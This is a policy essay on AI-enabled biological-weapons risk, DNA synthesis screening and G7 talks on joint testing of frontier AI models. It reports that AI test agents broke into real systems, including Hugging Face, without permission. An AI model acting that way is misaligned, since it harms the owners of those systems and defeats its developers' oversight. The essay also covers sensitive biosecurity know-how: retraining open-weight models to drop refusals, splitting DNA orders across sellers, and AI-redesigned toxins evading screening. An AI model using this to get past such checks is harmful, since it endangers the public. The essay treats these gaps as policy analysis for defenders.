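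Seth Donoughe of SecureBio draws a different conclusion from such cases. He told TIME that a major reason for past failures was a lack of the right expertise, which a good chatbot might supply. Aum had the money for equipment but could not easily hire a patient specialist who would ask no questions. His argument is plausible, but it assumes that the cult would have recognised and followed good advice, which many participants in the trial did not do.

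People with some training are a bigger concern than complete novices. The trial provides little evidence about people with training, because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The FBI concluded that an American army scientist who had worked with anthrax for many years sent the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. When Anthropic had chemists test Mythos 5, it found that the model gave more help to people who already knew more.

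### Does the result hold for newer models?

Participants in the trial mostly used models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. By the end of 2026 all of these models were several generations old, and the errors that held people back in 2025 may have become rarer. In December 2025 the British AI Security Institute reported that leading models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments, according to the Hindustan Times.

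A model's score on virology questions is evidently a poor guide to what a beginner can do with it, so higher scores alone would not show that newer models help novices more. o3 had already outscored 94% of the experts, and people with access to it still failed.

People may also have become better at using AI. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work, although the models could read images. Participants who used AI more did not do better, so more use alone is probably not enough. But newer products can carry out long tasks with less guidance, and a novice may no longer need to know which question to ask. Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be a good estimate of the worst case, partly for this reason.

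The trial could also overstate how much AI would help a real attacker, who would face safeguards and would have to find a laboratory. It is therefore weak evidence either that current models help attackers or that they don't. Governments need a new trial with current models, more participants and some people with partial training, but nobody appears to have published one.

AI developers have themselves run few trials of how much AI helps people make biological weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven developers and listed such a trial only for Anthropic. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days writing a plan and did no laboratory work.

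### The developers' danger levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model as High in biology if it could meaningfully help people with basic relevant training create known biological or chemical threats. In June 2025 OpenAI warned that its coming models would probably reach this level, Fortune (2025) reported. The next month OpenAI applied High safeguards to its ChatGPT agent as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. The framework also has a Critical level, which includes models that could help experts develop highly dangerous new threats. The Critical rating OpenAI announced for GPT-6 Astra was for cyber security.

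Anthropic divides the problem in a similar way:

- CB-1 is for known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
- CB-2 is for novel weapons. A model reaches it if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit.

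Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached the CB-1 threshold, though it says nobody can be fully confident whether a model has. It applies the safeguards because it can't rule out the danger. OpenAI gave its first High rating for the same reason, so neither label is evidence that a novice has succeeded, or would succeed, in making a biological weapon with the model's help. Anthropic judged that its smaller Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who could not otherwise make such weapons.

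#### How close Mythos 5 came to CB-2

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It expects the model could speed up a well-funded expert team and materially increase the team's chances of developing a new weapon.

The strongest sign of this came from a harmless exercise in planning how to protect rice from an engineered fungus. Anthropic paired six biologists, three specialists in plant disease and three generalists, with people skilled in using AI. Each pair had 16 hours to work with Mythos 5. Two of the generalist pairs produced better plans than all three specialist pairs. Independent graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

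This result suggests that the model can make up for missing specialist knowledge, but six pairs is a very small sample. Every pair had the model, so the time saving is the graders' guess, not a measurement. Nobody tested the plans by growing rice.

In another exercise, five teams of three used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack on paper. Each team had a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled AI user. The teams reported that the model gave moderate to high help with most stages, but every plan had critical gaps.

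Anthropic also used two unpublished design problems from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. In one, Mythos 5 had to predict how well RNA sequences would perform and then design better ones. Dyno had already given this problem to 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology. Mythos 5 made better predictions than 90% of them, and one of its eight attempts produced a better design than any of theirs.

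Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below the threshold for two main reasons. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it had poor strategic judgement. It sometimes identified a flaw in a plan but continued with it, and its timelines were too optimistic. In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

#### What outsiders have confirmed

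Outsiders did some of the testing. The consulting firm Deloitte supplied one panel of reviewers, SecureBio helped build several of the tests, and Dyno graded the RNA designs. But Anthropic chose the exercises and interpreted the results, and it did not publish an independent verdict on whether the model reached CB-2. Other researchers cannot easily repeat the work because they would need a version of the model without safeguards.

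Anthropic also could not check in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work. The claim that Mythos 5 materially helps expert weapons teams therefore rests on the opinions of a few experts and on tests of related skills. It may well be true, but there is much less evidence for it than for the finding that chatbots can answer virology questions.

Anthropic still acted on it by giving Fable 5, the public version of the model, new classifiers that block advanced biology requests, and by offering the full abilities only to vetted users. The company also admitted that a determined and well-funded state could have a significant chance of getting access to the unprotected model, for example by stealing its weights.

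### What biological design tools can do

In August 2026 Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that AI had helped design complete working genomes, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, learned from DNA sequences much as chatbots learn from text. Sixteen of the designs became viruses that infected and killed *E. coli* bacteria. The researchers had tested about 300 designs before releasing an early version of the work in September 2025.

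These viruses cannot infect people, and the researchers deliberately left viruses of humans, animals and plants out of the models' training data. Their genomes are about 5,400 letters of DNA long, compared with about 30,000 letters of RNA for a coronavirus. The work shows that AI can design a functioning virus, but not that it can design one that spreads among people and makes them ill. Skilled scientists had to make and test every design.

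A *New York Times* analysis in September, relayed by Enikos.gr, treats specialised AI models as a greater danger than today's chatbots. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks chatbots have so far had a relatively limited effect on the risk, but that this could change as specialised models develop. DNA sellers that check orders against known threats may also miss a protein that an AI design tool has altered.

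AI models trained on biological data would escape many rules based on training compute, because even a fairly small one can design new viruses or toxins if its data is good. A university could build one for far less than a frontier chatbot costs. A G7 testing standard for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would therefore leave out many of the tools that matter most for novel weapons.

The boundary between the two kinds of AI is becoming less clear. Mythos 5, a general-purpose model, did well on Dyno's design problems. Anthropic also said in June that Mythos 5, with only high-level human guidance, had trained a scientific model that beat one recently published in *Science* despite being 100 times smaller. Anthropic had not published the results at the time. If chatbots can build and run specialised models, people will need less expertise to use design tools, but they will still have to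 make and test what the tools design.

There is no public evidence that an AI agent has started or carried out a biological weapons project on its own, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*. But in September Anthropic said it had blocked several attempts by users who may have wanted to turn pathogens into weapons. Some of the requests seemed to come from state laboratories abroad, Enikos.gr reported. This does not prove what the users intended, since defensive research on pathogens can involve similar questions. If Anthropic's suspicions are right, the people seeking AI's help with weapons include trained scientists with government laboratories, who already have much of what the novices in the trial lacked.

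## Which biosecurity defences need international agreement?

Gene synthesis screening depends on other countries more than most defences against a biological attack, because a buyer refused by one seller can order DNA abroad. It may not need a treaty, since about 70% of the companies that sell gene-length DNA are in the United States, China and the EU. But none of the three yet requires all its sellers to screen. A government needs much less help from others to detect outbreaks and stockpile drugs, vaccines and masks. The G7 has a programme that could help poorer countries pay for biosecurity. The Biological Weapons Convention has far more members than the G7, including China, but no way of checking whether they comply.

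### Refusals and monitoring by AI developers

An attacker who uses a chatbot first has to get past the developer's safeguards. The model may refuse to answer, a classifier may block the reply, and staff may close the account. A government can require these safeguards from developers in its own territory, so the United States could on its own cover most of the strongest models.

A G7 standard for AI models could not cover open-weight models from other countries. When someone runs a model on their own computers, the developer cannot monitor how they use it, and they can often train it to stop refusing requests. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* points out that Chinese developers release more of their models openly than American developers do, and have done worse at keeping them from giving dangerous biological information. If the best Chinese models stay six to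 eight months behind the American ones, refusals by American models delay an attacker's access to a given ability by less than a year.

If one company's monitoring leads it to ban a user, that user can open an account with another company. Developers could warn each other and the police, but they would need legal permission to share customers' details, and the police would need to know how to act on them. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) call such reports an increasingly crucial complement to refusals. The three work for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity projects. Governments could probably pass on these warnings through existing police cooperation.

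### Biological data and design tools

Biological design tools learn from data, so governments could try to keep the most dangerous data away from them. They would need to withhold only a small part of all biological data, such as measurements of what makes a virus spread more easily between people. The developers of Evo 2 excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data, but that protection lasts only until someone retrains the model on the missing data, much of which is already public.

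Few developers take even this step. In February 2026 Epoch AI's database listed 1,196 biological AI models, of which 3.2% had documented safeguards and 2.5% a documented risk assessment, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *The Homology Trap* (2026). Many of the others presumably can't do anything dangerous, so these figures don't show how many models need safeguards. But about one in five models was adapted from an earlier one, so a capable model without safeguards can become the basis for many others.

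American lawmakers have concentrated on theft and sabotage. The Legal 500's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology And Biomanufacturing As Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a bill, introduced in September 2026, under which the federal cyber security agency would protect genetic data systems as critical infrastructure. As described there, the bill would not stop a university from publishing a dangerous dataset.

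One country can withhold results from research it pays for, but a laboratory elsewhere may repeat the experiment and publish. Limits on data therefore need agreement among the countries that do the research. Such limits come too late for data already online. Fairly few laboratories are equipped to work with the most dangerous pathogens, so an agreement among their main funders might cover most of the new data.

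### How sellers check an order

Almost every way of engineering a virus that could cause a pandemic requires synthetic DNA or RNA. Sentinel's staff write in *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), that they compared more than 200 other points at which someone could interrupt an attack, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. Sentinel funds work on screening, so it is not neutral, but the reasoning is sound. A DNA seller can see both the sequence and the customer, whereas a pipette seller can learn almost nothing from an order about what the buyer intends.

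Software first compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, looking for close as well as exact matches. A match doesn't prove that the order is dangerous, because harmless organisms share many genes with harmful ones, and a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to buy part of a dangerous virus. A specialist may therefore need to review the order.

The seller then checks whether the customer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate use for the sequence. It can look up their institution, publications and delivery address, and check sanctions lists. The seller may then ship the order, ask for more information or refuse. If it keeps records, investigators can later trace who bought what.

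Sellers of synthetic DNA began screening orders voluntarily in the late 2000s, after a much-publicised purchase of a fragment of smallpox DNA in 2006. Screening is still uneven. In 2025, IFP had a short piece of the Ebola virus genome delivered to a shared office, and nobody asked any questions.

#### Short fragments

Short pieces of DNA are harder to judge than whole genes because a short stretch from a dangerous virus may also occur in something harmless. Sellers who check very short pieces get more false alarms, but if they skip them, a buyer may be able to assemble a dangerous sequence from unchecked pieces.

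The American framework of 2024 began by screening sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the letters of DNA and RNA, and was due to lower that threshold to 50 in October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Even 50 may be too high, because an attacker could buy many shorter pieces from different sellers, a warning from Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that Wang (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Monrad and colleagues would extend screening to ever shorter pieces, because recent advances in genome assembly mean that checking gene-length DNA is no longer enough on its own.

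*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which researchers ordered fragments from 38 companies for a fictitious organisation that had no laboratory. Thirty-six companies shipped pieces that would have been enough to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus. These companies included 12 of the 13 members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen. IFP says that experts hotly debated the methods of what appears to be the same study, but that unpublished tests involving industry and governments support its general conclusion.

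Detecting dangerous DNA sequences ordered in fragments from different sellers is probably the part of screening that most needs international cooperation, because even perfect rules in one country would cover only some of the orders. A seller that receives an order for one fragment cannot tell what the customer bought elsewhere. Sellers would have to compare orders, including across borders, without exposing their customers' research. Zakaria and colleagues describe methods for judging fragments in the context of other orders as still at an early stage.

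#### Benchtop machines

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so no outside seller sees the sequence. The manufacturer can check who buys the machine, but the owner may use it for years, lend it or sell it. Under the American policy of November 2026, new machines may run only jobs that approved screening software has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

The policy does not cover machines already in laboratories. It encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs but doesn't require them to. Wang reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University raised this weakness with *Science*. An owner might also try to disable the check. Carter found in *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices* that central suppliers still made nearly all synthetic DNA, so there is time to fix this, although Monrad and colleagues know of nobody working on it full-time.

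A handful of manufacturers could provide most of the solution. If a large market such as the United States or the EU required a screening lock, a manufacturer might find it cheaper to build one into every machine. But a government could not rely on this if a foreign competitor sold unlocked machines elsewhere.

### AI-redesigned proteins

If AI can redesign a toxin so that it keeps its function but no longer resembles known toxins, screening software that looks for resemblance may miss it. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested this on a computer. They used openly available design tools to create more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four screening programs, according to heise online's *Study: Potentially dangerous AI-generated proteins are not always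 recognised*.

The programs reliably recognised the original proteins but not the variants, and the weakest program flagged only about a quarter of the variants. The researchers kept this confidential while they worked with the software makers on a fix. After the update, the programs flagged on average about 97% of the variants judged most likely to still work. They flagged a smaller share of the full set, but many of the variants in it would probably have been harmless.

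The researchers never produced the proteins, so the study does not show that anyone can make a weapon this way. Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* describes the designs as preserving a toxin's structure and "potentially" its function, so some of the variants that got past the software may have been useless. A toxin also doesn't spread from person to person as a virus does.

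The 97% could also be too optimistic because it covers whole sequences and comes from the tools and designs of the time. Zakaria and colleagues report that when other researchers split AI-redesigned sequences into fragments, the updated programs varied in how well they detected the fragments. Someone will have to keep paying for updates and checking that sellers install them, as Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* argues.

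The repair needed no agreement between governments. Software makers sent it to DNA companies around the world before the paper came out, and a company in any country could install it. But it did nothing about sellers that don't screen orders, and for now buying from them is much easier for an attacker than redesigning a protein.

### The rules in late 2026

The White House issued its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026, 15 months after Trump's deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main duties. Anyone who receives federal money for life science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesis machines, from certified suppliers. To be certified, suppliers must verify customers, screen orders of 50 nucleotides or more, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least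 eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will approve the screening software and test whether it works.

An institution can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, even if only one researcher broke the rules. The duties take full effect in October 2027.

The policy does not cover private buyers, and about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A supplier can therefore screen only its federally funded customers. NIST may also struggle to carry out its duties, because they depend on funding that Congress has not guaranteed. Even so, Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that moving from voluntary to verified screening was real progress, Wang reported.

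Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close much of this gap. NTI wants Congress to merge them into one law that covers every supplier, and hopes this will happen early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. *Open Letter* (2026), signed by Altman, Amodei and Hassabis and published by GEN on 3 June, called for mandatory screening and recordkeeping. That was two weeks before the Évian lunch where Amodei reportedly raised bioterrorism. The three company heads had therefore already made the same specific request, which Congress could grant without waiting for the G7.

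In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act with wider coverage. It would require all companies selling synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU to screen, and would also cover benchtop machines. National authorities would audit sellers and could fine them up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect adoption in 2027. Until then, member states have their own rules. France, for example, includes synthetic genetic material in its controls on dangerous microbes but has given sellers no guidance on how to screen, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*.

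The United Kingdom published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In August 2026, ministers were considering a legal requirement, according to unnamed people cited in The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). China has no national screening guidance, but two of its largest suppliers, BGI and Tsingke, belong to the industry consortium and attest that they screen.

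| Place or body | Main rule | Who has to screen | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy | Suppliers to federally funded buyers | Full effect in October 2027; bills for other sellers pending |
| EU | Proposed Biotech Act | All sellers in the EU | Adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | 2024 guidance | Nobody | Law under consideration in August |
| China | No national guidance | Nobody | Some large suppliers screen voluntarily |
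| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | All sellers, if it passes | Stalled over its provisions on genetic modification |
| Industry consortium | Common screening protocol | Members, by their own promise | In use |
| International Organization for Standardization | ISO 20688-2 | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it | Published in 2024 |

ISO 20688-2 is the first globally negotiated technical standard for screening orders for synthetic DNA. A law in one country and a purchasing contract in another could both refer to it, which could save governments from writing incompatible rules. But governments would still have to agree on which sequences are dangerous. Zakaria and colleagues note that sellers and regulators currently use different lists, length limits and rules for escalating a suspicious order.

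Only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening, according to the same paper. The others may screen without disclosing it. IFP counts only about 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA, with 33% in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the EU. These are shares of companies, and a large company may sell far more DNA than dozens of small ones.

### Who pays for screening?

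Sellers pay for the checks, but everyone benefits if they prevent a pandemic. A company that skips them can charge less and deliver faster, which explains why part of the industry wants regulation. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA synthesis company, argues in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* for the same conditions for every company, so that none has to choose between safety and revenue.

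Sequence checks are cheap, and some of the software is free. Checking customers costs more because it takes staff time. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A $14 check adds little to the price of a long gene but could cost more than a short fragment, so cheaper checks will matter more as sellers screen shorter fragments.

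The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, estimated that mandatory screening in the UK would bring benefits of £3.50 for every £1 spent, or a net £150 million a year over 20 years. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, expect a broadly similar result in the United States. The exact ratio is very uncertain because it depends on how likely a rare catastrophe is and how often screening would prevent it, but the low cost is better established. A national calculation also leaves out the benefit to other countries, so each government has a reason to spend less on screening than would be best for all countries.

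Poorer countries have more urgent uses for public money. Researchers in 15 African countries reported that their suppliers did little or no screening, largely because few of the countries' governments had clear rules. Zakaria and colleagues recommend that such countries start with basic sequence and identity checks, using free or subsidised tools, and add more advanced checks later. If international rules required the best available screening from the start, some suppliers might not take part.

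### The weakest link

Suppose 80% of the supply comes from sellers that screen orders, and those sellers detect 95% of dangerous orders. If an attacker picks a seller at random, the chance of detection is 0.80 × 0.95 = 76%, but it falls to zero if the attacker knows of a seller that doesn't screen and orders from it.

Better software would help little here. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% would increase the chance of catching the random order only from 76% to 79%, while extending screening to 95% of the supply with the same software would increase it to 90%. The informed attacker would still get through either way, which is why ChinaTalk warns that one poorly regulated supplier can defeat the system for everyone.

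IFP disagrees, because attackers usually don't know who screens. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden transmitter that let American police find stolen cars. Thefts fell sharply in cities where it was introduced, even though fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars did. In a model that IFP built with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande, raising coverage from 10% to 20% achieved almost nothing, but the benefit grew quickly once more than 50% to 60% of suppliers screened. IFP's target is for more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030.

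Refusing an order offers less protection if the attacker can then try another seller. In the example above, an attacker who keeps trying random sellers has a 56% chance of getting an order through within three attempts (1 − 0.76³). If the first seller to detect an order reports it and the police stop the attacker, the chance can't rise above the 24% for a single order. A seller in one country may therefore have to alert police in another. Mehta and Hopkins warn that mistrust between the United States and China can hinder the sharing of information about suspicious customers.

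The comparison with car theft is limited because a thief can switch to another crime if stealing cars becomes too risky, while a determined terrorist may spend months looking for a careless seller. IFP's argument also relies on attackers not knowing which sellers screen, and that is hard to keep secret. IFP warned in June against publishing lists of sellers that screen, but the American policy depends on certified suppliers, and buyers need to know who they are. An attacker could then look for a seller without a certificate. A law covering every seller in a country would avoid this problem.

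IFP is probably right about poorly informed attackers, who may also be the most likely to need a commercial supplier. A state laboratory or skilled group can find the gaps in screening or make its own DNA. Partial screening is therefore worth having against the amateurs Amodei worries about, but it isn't a reliable defence against experts.

Governments can extend their rules abroad without a treaty by setting conditions for access to their markets. Mehta and Hopkins say American buyers account for 30% to 40% of synthetic DNA purchases, and think American rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders. IFP found a German supplier that had already adopted better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. Market conditions have less influence on a supplier that sells only to local customers in a country without rules, and a contagious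 virus made there could still reach the United States.

### Detecting an outbreak

If an attack succeeds, the next task is to detect it early. A country can do much of this alone by testing patients and sewage and sequencing what it finds. It can also test arriving travellers and waste water from aircraft, which gives some warning of outbreaks abroad. Even domestic detection has gaps, however. American border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*.

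Countries still need each other for the earliest warning of an outbreak, because the first patients may be in another country. The World Health Organization's regulations require governments to report a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it, but the organisation cannot send inspectors to a country that refuses them. Governments also have reasons not to report. After South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, many countries banned flights from southern Africa.

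Countries would be more likely to report early if an agreement protected them from punishment for doing so, or compensated them for it. The G7 could promise this on behalf of its own members. It would also have to make up for a new weakness, since the United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026 while the other six members remained.

### Vaccines and other countermeasures

A rich country can protect itself well against some attacks. After the anthrax letters of 2001, American authorities gave preventive antibiotics to 32,000 people. The drugs already existed, and anthrax does not normally spread between people, so the United States did not depend on other governments to contain it.

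A new contagious virus would be much harder to deal with. COVID-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to the first approvals in Europe and North America. IFP points out that the global rollout was the fastest in history, but low-income countries then waited more than two years for adequate coverage. In 2021 the G7 backed a plan to have vaccines, tests and treatments ready within 100 days of the next pandemic threat.

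A government can pay for research and sign advance contracts with manufacturers on its own. But it will probably still need foreign ingredients, equipment or factories, and other governments may keep these for their own people. India, one of the world's largest vaccine producers, stopped most vaccine exports for several months in 2021 during a severe wave of infections. The most useful agreement would therefore be a promise to keep exporting supplies in an emergency, although leaders will be tempted to break it when their own hospitals are full.

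Countries can stockpile good masks and make indoor air cleaner with much less international cooperation. Both measures also work before anyone has identified the virus, which is an advantage if AI makes unfamiliar pathogens more likely. Gronvall told *Science* that screening is only one of many tools and that vaccines and hospital preparedness deserve more money. These would also help in a natural pandemic, so the money would be useful even if bioterrorism stays rare.

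### The G7's Global Partnership

The G7 already has a body for this kind of cooperation, the Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction. Leaders created it at their 2002 summit in Kananaskis and promised up to $20 billion over ten years. It first concentrated on weapons left over from the Soviet Union. It now has 31 members, including the EU, and also supports biosecurity, for example by helping African countries secure laboratories and train staff.

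The partnership is good at matching governments that have money with countries that need equipment or expertise. It could pay for free screening tools, train suppliers' staff and fund early work on ways to compare orders between companies. This would fit the approach Zakaria and colleagues recommend, and G7 governments could start without negotiating a new agreement.

But the partnership has no power to make laws, and China is not a member. It could help a small supplier in Kenya begin screening but could not require a large one in Shenzhen to do so. The Australia Group, in which the G7 countries and others coordinate export controls on biological and chemical goods, has the same gap. Its control list covers synthetic genetic material, but export controls do not apply to domestic sales.

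### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It took effect in 1975 and has nearly 190 members, including China, Russia and every G7 country. Members must also prevent anyone from making such weapons on their territory. United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges all countries to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. Neither text mentions gene synthesis screening, though a government could reasonably interpret the convention's duty of prevention as a duty to regulate DNA sellers.

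The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused country or an ally may have a veto. Several years of talks on an inspection system failed in 2001, when the United States decided that the system would expose American secrets without catching violators. In 2022 members set up a working group to discuss compliance and verification, among other subjects, but it works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement.

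The Soviet Union belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention from the time it took effect, and its case showed how much a member could hide. In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in the city of Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Investigators later mapped where the victims had been and found that these places formed a line downwind of a military plant, according to the Hindustan Times.

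In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention using an AI verification system, but he did not explain how the system would work. AI could plausibly help analysts compare countries' declarations with scientific papers, equipment purchases and satellite images. There is too much of this material, in too many languages, for a small staff to review.

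Legitimate and forbidden work can look almost identical from outside. Suppose 10 of 10,000 laboratories secretly work on weapons, and an AI system detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones. The system would produce 9 correct warnings and about 200 false ones. Someone would then have to visit the flagged laboratories to tell which warnings were correct, but the Biological Weapons Convention gives nobody the right to do that.

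An AI system could still help governments decide where to look, if they also agreed to answer questions or accept visits. They would need to agree on which data it used and let other members test it, because China is unlikely to trust findings from a system that only Americans can examine. Even a trusted system would mainly help detect secret state programmes. It would have little data on a small terrorist group that declares and publishes nothing, and police would probably find a DNA seller's order records more useful.

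## Why did the G7 not agree on joint testing in autumn 2026, and what was signed instead?

The United States would not join the other six members in agreeing to joint testing. France had proposed a high-level group to test frontier models and share information about incidents. American officials objected that the plan was vague and would create needless bureaucracy, and they wanted to finish their own assessment first. The ministers' meeting of 20 October therefore ended with only a chair's summary. On 9 November France launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with a different set of partners. At least six governments and nine AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The declaration is voluntary and has no deadlines or penalties.

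### The incidents of the summer

From July to September, disclosures showed that AI agents had reached real computer systems without permission. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in in July, before OpenAI had publicly identified the agents responsible as its own test agents, Topontiki.gr reported. Agents also tried to hack other businesses and governments, sometimes successfully, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Much of the earlier debate had been about what people might do with a released model, but in cases like the one at Hugging Face, the developer was still testing and no human attacker was involved. The victim may also be in a different country from the developer, and governments had no agreed way of telling each other what had happened. Joint testing and incident reporting therefore looked more urgent in September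 than they had at Évian.

### What France proposed

France met American resistance even before the summit. In late May, while the G7's digital ministers were negotiating a declaration, French officials told reporters that the United States was unwilling to discuss regulating "industry players" (Herrero, 2026, *US refuses to budge on environmental impact of tech*). The ministers did agree on a text, the *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026), which included commitments on AI safety. But Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI and digital affairs, had modest expectations of Washington. On the environmental effects of AI, she said her aim had been to secure recognition that the issue needed discussing (CP24, 2026).

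At Évian, Macron announced a platform for democracies to set common standards, and left the details to ministers. Le Hénanff described the outcome to the French Senate's economic affairs committee, at a hearing that Public Sénat's *Sécurité, emploi : quels sont les impacts de l'IA ?* (2026) dates to 4 November. She said she had held ministerial meetings in September and October to win commitments to a high-level group. The group would have tested the most advanced models and shared information about risks and incidents, according to UA.News' *US did not support France’s initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026), which relays a POLITICO report.

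Accounts of the September meeting differ slightly. Jiji Press's *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* called the October meeting the first gathering of the G7's digital ministers since May, so the September one was presumably informal. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, also brought together like-minded ministers on 18 September, according to a British-Canadian statement reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026). Four days later he said he had talked to his counterparts about an organisation to tackle AI safety, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Le Hénanff may have been referring to the same talks.

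### The chair's summary of 20 October

Ministers from all seven countries met online on 20 October with the EU and the OECD. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) describes France's summary of the meeting, based on the Japanese government's provisional translation. The summary covers risks from the models themselves, through security flaws or unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, and risks from people who misuse them for cyber attacks or to develop chemical, biological or radiological capabilities.

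According to the summary, the ministers discussed what developers could do about these risks at every stage, including before a model's release. They also saw a need to share information about risks and incidents in a coordinated way. They preferred to use existing efforts, such as the international network of AI institutes, the formal standards bodies and the Hiroshima reporting framework, with developers cooperating voluntarily.

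France mentioned the high-level group only as an option. It wrote that members had been able to consider several ways to strengthen coordination through existing G7 channels, and that a dedicated group was one of them. The summary lists four such channels:

- the digital and technology working group;
- a cyber security working group of national agencies;
- the cyber expert group, whose members come from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities;
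- the Ise-Shima cyber group, which under the French presidency belongs to the foreign ministers' track.

There is a reasonable case for linking the four groups. If an AI agent broke into banks in several countries through a flaw in widely used software, all four might have to respond, with none clearly in charge. The summary lists serious, fast-moving developments that affect several fields as one situation where a high-level group could help.

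However, this group would have been much weaker than the one Le Hénanff described to the senators. She wanted it to test models, whereas the group in the summary would help officials in different ministries work together. France may have reduced its request to win American agreement, but the United States still did not join a common statement.

Jiji Press reported the meeting more optimistically, writing that the ministers had agreed to strengthen cooperation and to consider common methods for assessing risks. That is compatible with the French account, since a minister can agree to consider a method without promising to use it. But reading the summary as G7 policy gives it too much weight, because it is the host's account and the United States did not put its name to it.

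### Why Washington refused

Le Hénanff told the senators that the United States wanted to follow its own approach and had asked the other members to wait for the results of its assessment. In the reported remarks, she did not say what that assessment covered or when it would end. A White House official told POLITICO anonymously that France had proposed a body without clearly defined responsibilities and that the administration was worried about unnecessary bureaucracy.

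The complaint about vagueness has some basis. Le Hénanff and the chair's summary describe the group's task differently, and neither specifies who would run the tests, which models they would cover or what would happen after a bad result. The complaint about bureaucracy is also fair up to a point, because the G7 already has four groups that work on parts of the problem, and the international network of institutes already runs joint tests. But both complaints are about the group's design, so Washington could have addressed them with a narrower proposal, and there is no public record that it offered one.

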